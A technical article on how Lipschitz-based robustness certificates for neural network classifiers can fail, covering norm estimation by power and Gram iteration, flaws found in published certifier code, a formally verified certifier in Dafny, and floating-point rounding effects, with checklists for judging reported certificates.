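Power iteration underestimates a layer's norm if it stops too early. For a layer with singular values 1 and 0.9 and a starting vector with equal parts along both directions, the estimate after one round is 0.962, while the true norm is 1. Eight layers with this error make the product of the norms 27% too small and the certified radius 37% too large. One can detect the error by running more rounds or starting from a different random vector and checking whether the bound rises.

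A vector that has stopped changing may have settled on the wrong direction. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe this problem with batch normalization, which multiplies each feature by its own factor. If the factors are 2 and 1, the vector settles on the first feature. If training later raises the second factor to 3, an iteration that continues from the stored vector still returns 2 instead of 3. They prevent this by adding a little noise to the vector in every round. For a final certificate, one can also restart the iteration from several random vectors.

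The simplest remedy is to run power iteration until it converges, but the number of rounds this takes depends on the layer. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) uses 100 rounds for its certified results. In a test reported in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023), power iteration had not converged after 2,000 rounds.

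Tsuzuku and colleagues also give an upper bound that holds with high probability. Let R_k be the estimate of the squared norm after k rounds, and let Δ be its last increase multiplied by the number of inputs to the layer. With a probability of at least 20%, the true squared norm exceeds R_k by no more than

(Δ + √(Δ·(4R_k + Δ))) / 2.

Taking the largest such bound from 128 random starts reduces the chance of failure to less than 10⁻¹². The formula also shows that the norm can exceed R_k by much more than the last increase. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and R_k = 1, a last increase of one millionth still allows a norm of 1.028.

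### Gram iteration

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping early costs radius but not soundness. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least the largest of them, σ₁. Replacing W with its Gram matrix WᵀW squares every singular value. After t such steps, taking the Frobenius norm and then undoing the squaring gives

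(Σ_i σ_i^p)^(1/p) ≥ σ₁, where p = 2^(t+1).

For singular values of 1 and 0.9, the bound is 1.345 at the start and 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001 after the next four steps. The pth powers of n singular values sum to at most n·σ₁^p, so the bound exceeds σ₁ by a factor of at most n^(1/p). For n = 512 and 12 steps, the bound is less than 0.1% too large, even if all the singular values are nearly equal. Power iteration has no such guarantee and slows down when the singular values are nearly equal.

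Repeated squaring can make the matrix entries overflow, so the program rescales the matrix at each step. Delattre and colleagues stress that the program must undo this rescaling at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound. Gram iteration also requires the matrix itself, which is huge for a convolution. With circular padding, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into many small ones, and the largest of their norms is the norm of the convolution. With zero padding, the matrix no longer splits this way, and *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) revisits the method for both kinds of padding.

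### Norms of the wrong operation

Even an accurately computed norm can make a certificate unsound if it is the norm of the wrong matrix. A common shortcut for convolutions is to reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and use that matrix's norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that this norm never exceeds the convolution's true norm and can be too small by a factor of up to √n, where n is the largest number of kernel positions that use the same input value. For a 3 × 3 kernel moving one pixel at a time, the factor can reach 3.

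A kernel that averages nine pixels attains this factor. Reshaped into a matrix, it is a single row of nine entries of 1/9, which has norm 1/3. But with circular padding, the convolution leaves an image of constant brightness unchanged, so its norm is 1. Using the reshaped kernel's norm instead would triple the certified radius, and each additional layer of this kind would triple it again.

Leaving batch normalization out of the bound causes a similar error. At test time, batch normalization divides each feature by a stored standard deviation, so a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no other scaling becomes ten times larger.

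Networks described as 1-Lipschitz may satisfy the constraint only approximately. Brau and colleagues explain that methods that add a penalty to the loss make the weight matrices only approximately orthogonal. If the largest singular value in each of 20 layers is 1.02, the product is 1.49, and a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 overstates the radius by 49%. Brau and colleagues also point out that standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so a product of norms cannot certify a network that contains such a layer.

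### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Even a correct formula can have a faulty implementation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three flaws in the published GloRo code.

One flaw was in the power iteration, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before rescaling it, to avoid dividing by zero. When the true length was much smaller than 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector was too short and the estimated norm was too small. Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST network. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which barely changes the network's true Lipschitz constant. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test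 images, and the code had certified all 8,682.

Another flaw was that the code excluded every class whose logit equalled the top one from the list of rivals, when it should have excluded only the predicted class. If all logits were equal, no rivals remained, and the code certified the input at any radius even though the input lay on a decision boundary. The third flaw was that rounding gave networks with extremely small weights a Lipschitz bound of zero.

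Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. The certifier uses the row-difference certificate. To compute a pair bound, it starts with an upper bound on ‖w_y − w_i‖ and multiplies it by a norm bound for each earlier layer in turn. The proof shows that, after each multiplication, the result is a valid pair bound for the part of the network covered so far. It needs three lemmas:

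- The length of a single row is an upper bound on the norm of the matrix that consists of that row.
- A norm bound for the row difference is a valid pair bound for the last layer alone.
- Multiplying a valid pair bound by the norm bound of the preceding layer gives a valid pair bound for the longer network.

A second verified routine compares every logit difference with ε times the bound for that pair of classes. The proof takes a few textbook facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as axioms.

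The program computes the norms by Gram iteration in exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts off each entry after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the norm of what it removed. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which approaches them from above.

The table gives the results for fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the only kind the certifier handles. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between the certified accuracy and that from the GloRo code.

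| Dataset | ε | Time to compute the bounds | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference from GloRo code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 98.4 | 95.40 | −0.01 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 89.1 | 79.54 | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 57.7 | 35.95 | −0.22 |

Rigorous norms therefore barely reduce certified accuracy on these networks. The CIFAR-10 figures are low because the architecture is simple. Once the bounds have been computed, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds.

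### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. If the certifier rounds a radius upwards, an adversarial example can lie inside it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports attacks that exploit this, with success rates of over 50% on random linear classifiers and 15% on an MNIST network. It counts an attack as successful if the rounded length of the perturbation is within the certified radius. As a defence, it proposes interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards. Using exact fractions also solves the problem.

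Neither remedy covers rounding in the network, because the Dafny proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray, a co-author of the verified certifier, searched for inputs that this certifier gets wrong and found them for all three networks in the table. The radii involved were far too small to matter in practice in float32, the usual 32-bit format, but were larger in 16-bit formats.

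Murray then altered the networks to increase rounding error, adding a bias of between one and four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect from the logits. These changes cancel in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the features lose most of their fractional part. The Lipschitz bound stays the same because it doesn't depend on biases. At the radii in the table, Murray found false certificates for 24 test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

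### The error in a logit difference

In float32, each operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴ (ignoring numbers close to zero). For a weight row w and a feature vector g with n entries, the computed inner product equals (w + Δw)·g. No entry of Δw is larger in absolute value than γ times the corresponding entry of w, where γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≈ n·u. The computer rounds the two logits separately, so the error in their difference is

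(Δw_y − Δw_i)·g,

which is at most

γ·‖ |w_y| + |w_i| ‖·‖g‖

in absolute value. Here |w| is the row with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bound contains the sum of the two rows rather than their difference because Δw_y and Δw_i can have opposite signs even when the rows are almost identical. Errors from the backbone largely cancel, since both logits use the same rounded features.

The certificate has to allow for rounding both at x and at the perturbed input. It therefore requires

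f_y(x) − f_i(x) > L_yi·ε + E_x + E_ball

for every rival class i, where E_x bounds the rounding error in the logit difference at x and E_ball bounds it anywhere within distance ε.

The two error terms matter most when the rows are long and nearly parallel. Suppose there are 512 features, the feature vector has length 10, the backbone bound is 1, and rounding occurs only in the last layer. Then γ is about 0.00003. If two rows have length 100 and are 0.1 apart, the computed logit difference can be off by up to 0.06 at each of the two inputs. For a logit difference of 0.2, the row-difference certificate gives a radius of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, but accounting for rounding reduces it to 0.73. For perpendicular rows of length 1 and the same original radius, rounding reduces the radius by only about 0.001.

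With these two classes alone, the √2 rule would certify a radius of 0.001 for the long rows. The true logit difference can fall by at most 0.0001 over that distance, so almost the whole margin is left for rounding errors. The row-difference certificate leaves none of the margin for them. Subtracting the mean row from both rows before deployment would shorten them to length 0.05 and make the rounding error negligible.

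### Certified accuracy at each precision

Murray measured how much this allowance lowers certified accuracy on six fully connected networks. In float64, the 64-bit format, the certifier passed the same inputs as in real arithmetic, while in float16 it passed none. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for float32. The last column uses the actual sizes of the rounding errors and features for each test input, measured with a float64 run of the same network.

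| Dataset | ε | Real arithmetic | Float32, worst-case bounds | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

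These are losses at a fixed radius, but the loss in radius can be estimated from the average increase in the required margin, which was 4% on MNIST and 109% on CIFAR-10. Since the required margin without rounding is L_yi·ε, a typical certified radius shrinks by about 0.01 on MNIST and by about 0.15 on CIFAR-10, where the loss exceeds the test radius of 0.141.

Network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost less than one point. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while L_yi·ε grows with ε. The length of a CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Most of the loss probably comes from worst-case assumptions rather than actual errors, since the measurements recovered more than half of it.

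Murray also made the norm computation much faster by running Gram iteration in float64 with a bound on its rounding errors. The computation took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network and gave almost the same norms as computing with exact fractions. The analysis does not yet cover specialised hardware operations, and the tests used only fully connected networks.

### Checks for a reported certificate

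Someone judging a published certificate can check the following:

- The certificate takes the minimum over all rival classes, not only the runner-up, and includes any that tie with the top logit. With a local bound, the radius must also not exceed that of the ball.
- The backbone bound covers every operation in the deployed network, including batch normalization, padding and branches. If the gradient of a logit difference is longer than its pair bound at any input, the bound is wrong.
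- The norms come from a method that gives upper bounds, or they stay the same after many more rounds of power iteration from new random starts.
- The paper states the number format in which the network runs. A proof for real numbers says little about a float16 network, and long, nearly parallel last-layer rows or very large biases are a warning sign even in float32.
- An attack on each certified image, at just under its own certified radius, finds no change of class. One success refutes the certificate, provided that an exact calculation confirms the distance. Failure doesn't confirm it.
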